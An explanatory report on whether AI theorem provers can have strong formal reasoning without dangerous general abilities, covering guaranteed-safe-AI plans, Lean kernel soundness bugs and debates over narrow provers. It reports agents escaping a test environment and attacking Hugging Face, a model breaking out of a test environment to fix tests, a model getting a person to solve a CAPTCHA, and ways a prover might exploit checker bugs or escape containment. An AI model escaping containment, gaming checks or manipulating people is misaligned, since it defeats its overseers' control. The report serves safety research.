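# Can formal reasoning skill be separated from dangerous general capabilities?

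## What formal proving involves and why its side effects matter

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language so precise that a computer program can check every step. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software that stores definitions and theorems and points out any gap in an argument. Leonardo de Moura started one proof assistant, Lean, at Microsoft in 2013, while working among people who used such tools to show that software had no bugs. He recalled in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving a program had no bugs used to cost ten times as much as building it, so people did it only in critical fields such as cryptography.

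AI systems now write Lean proofs on a scale that no human team could match. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a foundational unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read. By the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean had run the code through its checker and expressed "full confidence" in it.

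Some AI safety researchers want to apply the same division of labour to machines. A very capable AI would write a proof that some program, device or other AI stays within set limits, and a small, simple program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI. But an AI that can write such difficult proofs may also be able to plan, manipulate people, work out that it is being tested, or break into computers. If so, the tool for making AI safe would be another system that people need protection from. This report asks whether an AI can have the proving skill without these other abilities.

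### A guarantee that rests on the proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan in its general form. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in the terms of that model. A verifier then guarantees that the system meets the specification, ideally with a proof that covers every possible input, or otherwise with a bound on the probability of a violation. One of the paper's examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification requires the AI to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the AI has to verify for each sequence that the risk stays below a cautious limit.

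Why insist on proof, when tests are so much cheaper? Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, give the reason in logical notation. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, after s steps on input x, has broken the rule. Then P is safe when

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s),

that is, when no input and no number of steps leads to a violation. One counterexample refutes this, and no finite pile of passed tests establishes it. A proof gets around the infinity with an invariant, a property of the program's state that holds at the start, that no single step destroys, and that rules out a violation. Each of those is a fact about one state or one step, which a prover can establish from the code. By induction they cover every run.

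Formal proving has worked outside the laboratory. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the British research agency ARIA, Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof of its properties. It withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show, for a simple case, that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, this lower bound is about 90 per cent.

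The plan is still attractive because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, so the search can be very hard, while the check is quick. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath. They conclude that people can validate a proof whether or not the AI that produced it is aligned with their goals. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the first version of the ARIA thesis, relied on the same difference. Opaque AI systems would search for proofs, and a checker simple enough for people to verify by hand would check them.

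### One line of Lean

Here is a complete theorem:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

It means that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. A prover receives everything to the left of `:=`. That part introduces two arbitrary statements, p and q, gives the label h to the assumption that both are true, and ends with the goal, q ∧ p. The prover has to output the part on the right, which is a pair containing the second half of h followed by the first half.

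Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. So its kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects finished proofs, has a single job. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes that job as determining whether a given object t has a given type T. If the prover had answered ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, the kernel would have rejected it, because that pair proves p ∧ q and the goal was q ∧ p.

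Real proofs are longer, and people and models usually write them in a more convenient language, which Lean translates into the core logic before the kernel checks it. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) calls the kernel the smallest and most trusted piece. How the prover found the proof does not affect the check. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), an account of a hardware project in which no human reviewed any proof, review covered only whether the proof checked and whether the statement was the intended one.

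Problems arise with the second question. Lean lets users add new axioms, so a file can compile without proving what its reader thinks it proves. The verification tool in *AXLE* (2026) therefore rejects any axiom beyond three standard ones. A subtler problem is that the statement itself may be the wrong one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean. The proof passed, even on checkers that outsiders had built, but Superinteressante reported that mathematicians went on arguing about whether it answered the original question.

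Finding a proof, writing a specification and modelling the world are different jobs. Finding a proof starts from a fixed statement and requires rules of inference and a lot of ingenuity. Writing a specification means turning what people want into such a statement, which nobody has done for most software. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that an AI can verify an application only after someone has laid down how it should behave. Modelling the world requires facts about cells, power grids or people. World knowledge is needed mainly for specification and modelling, where the demands can be very high. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that an accurate and interpretable model of human behaviour would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI assistance, and machines to produce the code and the proof.

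The idea of a narrow prover depends on this division of jobs, because a single system that did all three would have to know about the world. The division still leaves some risk. Kang and Kim list four ways a deployed system can be unsafe even though the checker has accepted a proof that it is safe: the checker has a bug, the underlying theory is inconsistent, the definitions fail to capture what people mean by safety, or the model that was proved safe does not match the deployed system.

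### How models learn to prove

A specialized prover is a model trained mainly to write formal proofs. One example is Leanstral 1.5, from the French company Mistral. Mistral says it solves 587 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and scores 34 per cent on a set of doctoral-level algebra tasks (The Decoder, *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs*). A general-purpose model such as Claude is trained on broad text and many kinds of task, and may also write proofs.

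Two training methods matter for both. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a model to imitate example solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model makes its own attempts, a program checks each answer or proof, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. With Lean, the kernel can supply the reward. Programme director David Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that this signal is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case, while tests cover only the cases someone thought of.

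Such a reward neither requires nor penalises other skills the model picks up in training, such as persuasion. Researchers call a change in ability on tasks that the training did not cover "transfer", and much of the disagreement about provers is over how much transfer to expect. A prover's other abilities also depend on the model it starts from. Mistral's recipe was mid-training, then SFT, then RL, and mid-training usually means further training of an existing language model. Even a specialized prover may therefore inherit a good deal from text unrelated to proofs.

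### Five dangerous capabilities

The dangerous general capabilities at issue are real-world planning, persuasion, situational awareness, cyber attack and sustained autonomous action.

Planning in the real world is choosing and revising steps towards a goal when the outcome depends on people, machines and institutions. Searching for a proof also involves choosing steps, but whether it takes the same skill is disputed. Persuasion is changing what people believe or do. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, how people run it and whether they are testing it, and its ability to act on that knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues worry about a system that detects features unique to the test environment and uses them to subvert the evaluation. Cyber attack is finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems. Sustained autonomous action is carrying a task through many steps without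 human direction. It usually happens in an agentic system, where a model runs in a loop with tools so that it can act, see the result and act again.

The last two appeared together in July 2026. Kang and Kim recount that agents running on an unreleased OpenAI research model left an isolated test environment through the one component that had limited internet access. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they ran code on dozens of servers and harvested credentials. Kang and Kim argue that these agents and the AI systems that produce proofs run the same loop, in which a statistical model proposes candidates and a mechanical check keeps whatever works. The similarity is real but limited, because any trial and error with a reliable test works this way. It doesn't follow that a model that makes good guesses about proofs also makes good guesses about exploits.

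A single system often has both formal reasoning skill and dangerous abilities, but this is weak evidence that the two can't be separated. Tegmark and Omohundro's list of what language models could already do in 2023 includes writing code, proving theorems, planning attacks, and deceiving and manipulating people, but those models had learned from text about all of these things.

### Three senses of "separable"

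People who disagree about narrow provers are often answering different questions. Formal skill is separable in principle if a strong but narrow prover could exist, separable by default if ordinary training would produce one, and separable in practice if developers would choose to build one.

Some inferences between these are valid. If ordinary training produces narrow provers, then narrow provers can exist, and if they can't exist, no developer can build one, however good their intentions. But most of the tempting inferences fail. If a general-purpose model gets better at both proofs and persuasion over the same months, that is evidence about only one way of training, and different training data might have produced a different result. If a small prover is very poor at everything except Lean, that shows narrowness is possible at that prover's level, which may be well below the level needed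 for a proof about a power grid.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mixes the senses. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover, sees only mathematics and computer science, and so never gains significant knowledge of the outside world. They think such systems might do much of the work of verification at a near-expert level, which is some way short of superhuman. Yet the training recipe they outline starts with a language model that indexes the whole mathematical literature. They put that model at the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which covers systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. The recipe's prover is also a large language model. Perhaps someone could build the narrow agent another way, but the obvious method uses models that are not narrow.

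ARIA's history is relevant to the third sense. In November 2025 the agency abandoned its plan to fund a dedicated team for specialised AI, because Dalrymple now expected frontier models to gain many of the needed abilities soon anyway. According to Ammann, £18 million went to tools instead. This is decent evidence about incentives, because a public body with an explicit safety mission considered the cost of specialised systems and decided not to fund them. It is not evidence that a narrow prover is impossible, since ARIA had not tried to build one and even its 2024 thesis started from pre-trained frontier models.

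### What turns on the answer

The checker rejects a bad proof no matter what wrote it, so in principle the prover's other capabilities don't matter to the plan. But checking proofs may not be enough, for two reasons.

The first is that the kernel is also a program. A soundness bug lets it accept a proof of a false statement, and several such bugs were discovered in the summer of 2026. Lean's release notes of 22 July (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. That bug did not affect the procedure that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, but another bug, described in Lean's notes of 28 July (2026), did. Lean's notes on a later version describe three more ways to prove a false statement. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three, using the company's internal models.

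Independent checkers help because, as Hindustan Times reasonably points out, a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. But Ramana Kumar, who found the second July bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in an outside checker. Lean's developers have fixed the faults in their kernel. The three that Selsam reported need a deliberately constructed input, which an honest prover would be very unlikely to produce by accident, but a prover skilled at cyberattacks might produce one on purpose.

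The second reason is that the kernel checks only finished proofs. It doesn't constrain what the prover does while it trains or searches, with whatever tools and network access it has. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists a version of the plan in which only formally verified code is deployed, and that code contains less knowledge than the AI that wrote it. This is a sensible precaution for users, but the AI still has to run to write the code. The July agents did their damage during an evaluation, before OpenAI had released the model.

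If a strong enough prover is also dangerous, its developers need isolation, limits on tools, monitoring and several independent checkers in place before it writes its first proof. Those safeguards cannot rest on proofs the prover has yet to supply. The plan would therefore need another method of keeping a dangerous AI in check during the proving, even though much of the plan's appeal was that it would supply such a method. Ammann lists a version of this problem among her open questions: the programme assumes that AI agents can help without being trusted blindly, but how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

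If a strong prover can be narrow, developers could build it earlier and with lighter precautions. They could use it for the tasks that Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with, such as proving that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, and a failure would mostly waste computing time.

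## The case that a superhuman prover can stay narrow

The case for a narrow prover starts with the fact that mathematical axioms contain no information about people or computer networks. The Peano axioms, the usual starting point for arithmetic, describe zero, the operation of adding one, and the principle of induction. A system could derive theorems from them indefinitely without learning what a password or a network port is. To persuade an engineer to release it from a laboratory, it would have to know that engineers and laboratories exist, and it could not deduce this from axioms about numbers, however intelligent it was.

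Probability theory makes this more exact. Let T be a theorem, and let w be a full description of one way the physical world could be. T is true however the world is, so P(T | w) = 1 for every w, and P(T) = 1 too. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(w | T) = P(T | w) · P(w) / P(T) = P(w).

An ideal reasoner learns nothing about which world it lives in from a theorem T, or from a million more theorems. But it could learn something from how a collection of theorems was put together, because people picked the theorems, wrote the numerals in base ten and gave the lemmas English names, and in a different world they might have chosen differently. So the premise is very strong for mathematics itself and weaker for any training set that people have assembled.

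### The "math-proof AI"

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI risk, discussed the idea in some detail under TsviBT (2024), *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a post about making people intelligent enough to handle the arrival of advanced AI. Two of them defended a "math-proof AI" and a third argued against it.

One defender argued that an agent that thinks only about mathematical problems won't take over the world, because it need not know that there is a world. An objection is that solving the problems may take computing power, which would give the agent a reason to seize more. The better reply is that an agent that has never heard of computers can't plan to seize them. The defender instead replied that people will build plenty of computing power anyway, since ordinary deep learning already uses a lot. That reply is poor because the amount of hardware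 people buy doesn't determine whether an agent would want more.

The other defender granted that training might accidentally produce an agent, but argued that this wouldn't matter if developers had filtered its data and simulations and disguised the hardware it ran on. Even a superhumanly clever agent would then lack the clues to work out that it could hack its way out, or that it might be able to manipulate a hidden operator. This defender thought an agent that specialized in mathematics couldn't work this out, though one that specialized in human biology perhaps could.

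The same defender also set a modest target, a "slightly superhuman proof assistant". The defender conceded that an immensely powerful agent might escape without any direct knowledge of its hardware or its operators, but argued that the proof assistant would need nowhere near that much power. Much of the argument's plausibility comes from this restriction to systems somewhat better than the best human mathematicians, and it gives no assurance about systems far beyond them.

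The two defenders differed over training data. One suggested using none at all, in the style of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned games by playing them, and asked whether anyone expected such a system to derive the physical world from the Peano axioms. The other had in mind training on pure mathematics, and thought that a harder case, mathematics plus programming, might still be feasible if developers first "dehumanized" the code by removing variable names and any other detail that hinted at the physical universe. A variable called `customer_email` reveals that there are customers and that they have email. Other clues are harder to remove than names. A routine that calculates dates contains the sequence 31, 28, 31, 30 whatever its variables are called, and a program that waits and tries again after a failed connection reveals that connections fail. Pure mathematics contains fewer such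 clues, so the argument that a prover would stay ignorant of the world is much stronger for mathematics than for code.

### What training rewards

The case rests on the prover's motives as well as its ignorance. Forum defenders of narrow AI usually make the argument about motive using chess. Suppose gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score, trains a model only on chess. Training tends to remove any processing unrelated to the game, because it uses capacity that could go to chess. Thoughts about the outside world would start to improve the score only once they were good enough to subvert the training process, and training removes the useless early stages before they can develop that far. If the model has spare capacity, nothing pushes it to use that capacity for thoughts about its operators.

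The same reasoning applies to mathematics, though its proponents concede that it doesn't cover mathematics drawn from real-world data or mathematics about the AI itself. The argument is about what training favours, so it doesn't rule out an unwanted ability arising as a by-product of a wanted one. But it does explain why making a chess program stronger doesn't make it pursue goals beyond chess.

Game-playing systems are also the best precedent for narrow superhuman skill. AlphaZero, DeepMind's champion at Go, played tens of millions of games against itself and, as Varoquaux explains, found strategies that did not come from human players. This training did not make it good at persuading people or breaking into servers. Varoquaux adds that such learning works only where a system can run experiments very quickly, as in a computer game. Formal mathematics meets this condition fairly well, because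 a proof checker can judge an attempt without waiting for real-world results.

Asterisk's *Automating Math* asks whether AI could "solve" mathematics as it has essentially solved chess and Go, and observes that reinforcement learning suits games in narrow, closed worlds. Mathematics is much less closed. A Go program can train against itself, so its opponent is always equally strong and the difficulty rises as it improves. A prover has no opponent to set the difficulty, so someone has to decide which statements are worth proving, and most random formulas are of no interest. One forum writer thought it would be "pretty crazy" to see a system without human data prove even Cantor's theorem, a standard result about infinite sets, from the axioms of set theory.

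Researchers have borrowed AlphaZero's search but still trained their provers on human examples. In 2022, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues built a prover around a search algorithm inspired by AlphaZero. With that search alone, a model trained on annotated proofs proved 65.4 per cent of a held-out set of Metamath theorems. Such a prover is trained on human writing, though only in a formal language, and a general-purpose model that also writes proofs is trained on far more of it. AlphaZero shows that superhuman skill can be narrow when a system generates all its own training data, but nobody has yet built a top prover that way.

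Another difference between Go and mathematics is that a mathematical statement can describe a program, an electricity grid or a market, while a position on a Go board can describe only Go.

### Locks, language and usefulness

The critic in the LessWrong exchange first argued that nobody knows how to keep a computer safe from people, so we shouldn't expect one to contain a superhuman system running on it. In the critic's view, the system would need very few facts about human life to break out of its software, take over the machines around it and infect a developer's computer when the developer logged in to fix a fault. The critic thought developers would log in because nobody would spend ten million dollars on a training run and then measure only a few proof tasks.

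The defender replied that a system near the level of human genius, trained only on pure mathematics, would be unlikely to hack its way out because it could not infer the information it needed from mathematics alone. This is a good answer to attacks that depend on facts about operating systems or people, but a weaker one for attacks on the proof checker, the one piece of software that a prover interacts with. During training, the prover gets a reward whenever the checker accepts a proof, so it gradually learns how the checker behaves. If the checker's kernel has a soundness bug, of the kind found in Lean in 2026, the prover might stumble on it without any information that the checker is a program. It would then have learned something about its surroundings that no axiom implies. Exploiting a kernel bug falls far short of controlling a server room, but the possibility means the defender can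 claim only that the prover would have very little information about computers, not that it would have none.

The critic also pointed out that people have to communicate with the system. For its work to matter, they will probably need to understand its proofs, not just get a yes or no to each question. An AI that can explain its proofs to people has much more opportunity to influence them than one that only answers yes or no.

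One way around this is to split the work between two models. *AI that shouldn't work, yet kind of does*, a proposal on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a prover called ZFCbot, named after the standard axioms of set theory. Developers would train it only to prove formal theorems, perhaps on random formulas, and then freeze it. A separate language model would translate informal questions into formal ones, send them to ZFCbot and use the answers. To find out from ZFCbot what a superintelligence would do, the language model would have to include the superintelligence's code in the question. It would have to invent that code itself, despite being the weaker of the two at mathematics. Running the code through ZFCbot would also be slow. If proofs can have at most a million symbols, and a proof follows a program one step at a time, the program can run for at most a million steps.

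The proposal's author describes the design as held together by "duct tape and hope". Asked which half was more worrying, a commenter said it was by far the language model, which has to know about human research to think of useful questions. The prover stays narrow in this design, but the danger moves to the language model. Facts about the world can also pass from the language model to ZFCbot if developers keep training ZFCbot on whatever the language model asks. Where people write the formal statements themselves and a kernel checks the answers, they can do without the language model, and the communication problem mostly goes away.

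The critic couldn't see how to get "world-saving work" out of such a prover. The defender did not believe that a math-proof AI would enable such work either, and claimed only that, at a given level of mathematical skill, people could have a narrow mathematical assistant more safely than a general AI that also knew about computers and humans. TsviBT's post suggests a reason for this shared pessimism. It treats the arrival of advanced AI as a problem that will probably require new philosophy, and a prover can't begin until someone has turned that philosophy into a theorem to prove. Others on the forum have also complained that the hard part of aligning AI is finding the right definitions and statements, with the proofs coming afterwards.

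Plans for guaranteed safe AI include work that a narrow prover could do, since people write the specification and the machine finds the proof. But useful statements contain a lot of information. For example, a statement that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials has to include the login code, or a model of it, and describe what an attacker can do. A prover that started with no knowledge of computers would be given information about them in the statements it had to prove.

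*Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?* finds no way to bound the problems that superhuman mathematical reasoning could solve, or to rule out the pursuit of real-world goals as one of them. A defender of narrowness can answer that somebody must first state the problem. The prover won't plan an attack on an electricity grid unless a person gives it a mathematical model of the grid and asks for the weak point. That is a fair answer to fears that a prover will act on its own, but it gives no protection against the person, who could also ask for help breaking a cryptographic scheme and might find the prover very good at it.

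### The prover as a bounded service

If useful questions carry facts about the world, one remedy is to keep the prover from accumulating them. K. Eric Drexler's work offers a general way to think about this. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) traced the usual picture of advanced AI, a mind inside a goal-directed agent, to an idealized model of human decision makers. He started instead from how people produce AI. In his EA Global talk of the same name (2018), he observed that AI systems come out of research and development and perform tasks "in bounded time with bounded resources". Research and development consists of fairly narrow technical tasks, so people could automate it piece by piece, and progress towards very high capability wouldn't need a single agent in charge.

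LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts a service of this kind with an agent that pursues open-ended goals with no time limit. Drexler accepted that people could build agents. In a line quoted on the EA Forum, he called them "a class of service-providing products" rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress.

A prover fits the description of a service very well. It receives a statement and a computing budget of, say, one hour, returns a proof or reports failure, and then stops. The next request goes to a fresh copy with the same fixed parameters, so whatever the last copy learned about login code is gone. No project can last longer than an hour unless one copy finds a way to leave notes for another.

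But limiting a model's task does not limit its knowledge. A general-purpose model given one theorem and one hour still has everything it learned from reading about people and computers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation, which is a tightly bounded assignment. Four years after his report, Drexler wrote a retrospective, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. He judged that the report's abstract model fitted the new reality quite well, even though systems based on large language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". The divergence matters a great deal for a narrow prover, because developers now often build a narrow service by giving a broad model a limited task.

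Developers also have a financial incentive to build autonomous agents. One reader of Drexler objected that bounded services may do everything the productive economy needs, but a person who simply wants to get richer would pay a great deal for an agent that could earn money unsupervised. So Drexler's argument supports separability in principle, but it is much weaker as a forecast of what developers will choose to build.

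### Companies in pursuit of mathematical superintelligence

Some companies have nevertheless chosen to put mathematics first. Harmonic, which develops a prover called Aristotle, says it is building "mathematical superintelligence". It argues that truthful and explainable AI needs powerful, verifiable reasoning, and that mathematics is the language of reasoning. Harmonic has a commercial interest in this argument. In the July 2025 press release announcing Aristotle, it called the prover the only model built from the ground up to be "hallucination-free" and claimed formally verified, gold-medal-level results at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Its chief executive, Tudor Achim, was more careful in a remark quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content*, limiting the guarantee to "quantitative reasoning domains".

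Even in that careful form, the guarantee covers only whether Aristotle's answers are correct. A system that gives only correct proofs could still be able to deceive people or attack computers, so the guarantee is not evidence that Aristotle lacks dangerous general capabilities.

Harmonic also has ambitions well beyond mathematics. When it announced a $100 million funding round, it promised to build its technology into "real-world applications" and said it expected Aristotle to contribute to open problems in physics and computer science. On a sponsor's card for a 2026 event, Harmonic described its method as automated theorem proving combined with "recursive self-improvement". This may only mean that the prover trains on its own successful proofs, which would be harmless enough. If it means an AI that studies and redesigns itself, it falls under one of the two exceptions that defenders of narrow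 training make, because the system would be learning about a real object in the world.

Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematical reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a reason to expect more of this. He told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that companies are so interested in AI for mathematics partly because they are recognizing that "the key to general intelligence" lies in combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics. Investors who share that view have little reason to want a prover to stay narrow.

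## The case that strong formal reasoning brings general capability

The companies that Avigad described hope that mathematics will lead them to general intelligence. Some AI safety researchers expect much the same and think it dangerous, because a system that can prove very hard theorems would have skills it could also use on people, machines and institutions.

This position contains two claims. The stronger is that formal skill requires general capability, so nobody could build a strong prover without it. The weaker is that the systems people build usually have both. A single narrow superhuman prover would refute the stronger claim but barely affect the weaker one. Many general-purpose models that prove theorems brilliantly would support the weaker claim without showing that general capability is necessary. Even if only the weaker claim is true, a developer who needs a strong prover next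 year will probably have to guard the best one available. But trying to build a narrow prover would be pointless only if the stronger claim were true.

### Skills that hard proofs need

Someone trying to prove a hard theorem needs the same skills as a manager with a late project. Proving the theorem involves choosing which intermediate results are worth proving, seeing similarities to problems already solved, noticing when an approach has failed, and deciding how long to spend on each idea.

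Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, made a version of this case in a 2021 written exchange with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. He thought that training a model to search very well in one domain would tend to produce machinery that also works in others. He described search in very general terms, as finding an input x whose result R(x) gets a high score S(R(x)). For a prover, x is a candidate proof, R(x) is the checker's verdict, and S is high if the verdict is "accepted". For someone planning in the world, x is a series of actions, R(x) is what happens as a result, and S measures how good that outcome is for the planner. Yudkowsky compared a model trained in one domain to a system trained only to drive red cars, which will also be able to drive blue ones.

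His main evidence was human history. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and dealing with other people, and those brains could also prove theorems. Ngo replied that evolution had trained people to survive in a harsh world and to compete for power, whereas training on mathematics would teach neither. The genome is also too small to pass on much knowledge, so each person must learn about the world afresh, which favours general learning ability. Ngo's reply is a good one, because the fact that general minds can learn mathematics does not imply that training a mind on mathematics would make it general.

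Yudkowsky also argued that people who don't know what two skills have in common will overestimate how easily the skills can be separated. Ngo suggested an opposite bias, towards lumping together abilities that nobody understands. Yudkowsky accepted this, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would expect anything that can see to hear as well. Both biases are plausible, so neither person's intuition is strong evidence.

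The car comparison leaves out a difference in R. A red car and a blue car respond identically to the steering wheel, but a proof checker and a security guard have almost nothing in common. The rules of logic fix exactly how the checker responds, while a planner has to learn from experience how guards respond. The argument supports a more modest worry, that a prover with excellent search but no information about people might quickly learn to manipulate them once it had that information.

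The game-playing program AlphaZero is a partial counterexample. It divides its search effort among moves and abandons lines that are going badly, but it can't do this outside its games, so at least some of the skills on the list can exist in a form that works in only one domain. Choosing a useful lemma may be different, because there is no fixed set of lemmas to choose from, as there is with legal moves.

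Yudkowsky himself conceded that it was plausible, though not certain, that people could build a shallow system to prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory. It would learn a huge number of proof patterns through self-play and search very deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. An outer search procedure like AlphaZero's could direct it, perhaps without any ability to reflect on itself. He also expected theorem proving to lead to dangerous abilities more slowly than most other skills would. His objection was largely that he knew of no theorem whose proof would save the world. He thought science was much more dangerous than proving, because it requires a model of the real world, well-chosen experiments and results that people can understand and judge.

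So one of the best-known proponents of a deep link between mathematical and dangerous abilities did not claim that formal proof requires that link. But his concession covered only theorems slightly beyond human reach, and harder ones might need the deeper kind of thinking. Neither he nor Ngo had a way to tell how hard a theorem must be before it does.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It*, makes the general argument that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Both were general-purpose language models that already had information about computers and people, so the examples are evidence that the abilities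 arrive together, but not that a theorem prover must acquire them.

### Systems that choose their own actions

Another argument is about how strong systems work. Holden Karnofsky, then a prominent charity evaluator, proposed that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it. An agent would also carry out the action it found best. A prover that returns a proof and stops seems a very clear example of a tool.

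Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tool AIs will lose to agent AIs, partly for economic reasons. If human approval takes half the time in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed, so its owners will want to remove the human. The argument is strong for trading but weaker for proofs, because a small program already checks them. The slow human job in formal verification is writing the specification, and the same pressure would push developers to automate that job, which does require information about the world.

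Branwen also claims that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses what to compute and what to learn from uses its resources more efficiently. Suppose a program has to find a cut-off point on a line, and can learn only whether a given point lies above or below it. With randomly chosen points, it needs on the order of 1/ε examples to reduce its error to ε. If it chooses each point itself, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand. A prover that decides which lemma to attempt and which problems to practise on should have a similar advantage, though probably a smaller one.

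Branwen also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool: an agent can always decline to act, in which case it is just a tool. He acknowledges that a reader could accept this proof and still think the two equally intelligent. The proof also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, so a tool might perform better on a fixed budget.

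The main problem with Branwen's argument is how broadly it defines an action. Branwen's list runs from a network deciding which part of its input to focus on, through choosing training data and designing the network, to acting in the outside world. Most of these happen entirely inside a computer. One critic, who worked in automated trading, objected that choosing training examples is very far from full autonomy. Branwen's own example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, fits this objection. AlphaGo rose from professional to superhuman level by choosing its own moves in games against itself, but like AlphaZero it remained a game-playing program.

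The argument gives good reason to expect that the strongest provers will direct their own search and practice, but much less reason to expect that they will be able to persuade people or attack computers. The risk grows when developers let a prover search the internet, run programs and keep long-term notes, because each of these could help the prover learn about its surroundings as well as find proofs. Developers can withhold these resources, but their prover may then be weaker than a competitor's.

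Another critic of the essay thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a large, fixed body of data, and that agency adds fairly little. If that is right, a strong prover needs less agency than Branwen supposes. But it may still not be narrow, because the largest body of data available is human writing, which is full of facts about people and computers.

### The unit distance problem

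The third argument appeals to the record: general-purpose models are in fact solving very hard mathematical problems. The most discussed case of early 2026 was the unit distance problem, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Given n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and an ordinary square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid gives

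n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs for some constant C. Since log log n grows without limit, the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. The best upper bound, which dates from 1984, is on the order of n^(4/3).

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. The original proof did not give a value for δ. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that the exponent could be 1.014114.

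The construction generalizes Erdős's grid, whose points are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model used richer number systems, in which each number has f complex coordinates, and let f grow. It needed systems containing many numbers whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. Adding one of these numbers to every grid point inside a box moves each coordinate by a distance of 1, and many of the shifted points are still in the box. The construction then keeps only one coordinate of each point, which places all the points in a plane, and each shift that stayed in the box gives a pair of points one unit apart. There are at most Aᶠ points and at least about Bᶠ pairs, where A and B do not depend on f. If B is greater than A, the number of pairs is at least roughly the number of points raised to the power log B / log A, which stays above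 1 however large f becomes. The hard part is showing that suitable number systems exist, which the model did using established results in algebraic number theory.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and colleagues published a shorter proof that they had checked themselves, with comments from each of the nine mathematicians. They report that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Lean versions came later. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes two separate ones, of 14,831 and about 33,000 lines, which both take the same two older theorems as given. The original achievement was therefore finding an argument, which other systems later turned into a formal proof.

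The outside checking mattered because OpenAI had damaged its credibility with an earlier claim about Erdős problems. Shein (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, recounts that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had only found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems and called that claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", was one of the nine mathematicians who endorsed the new result.

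### Why general models are ahead

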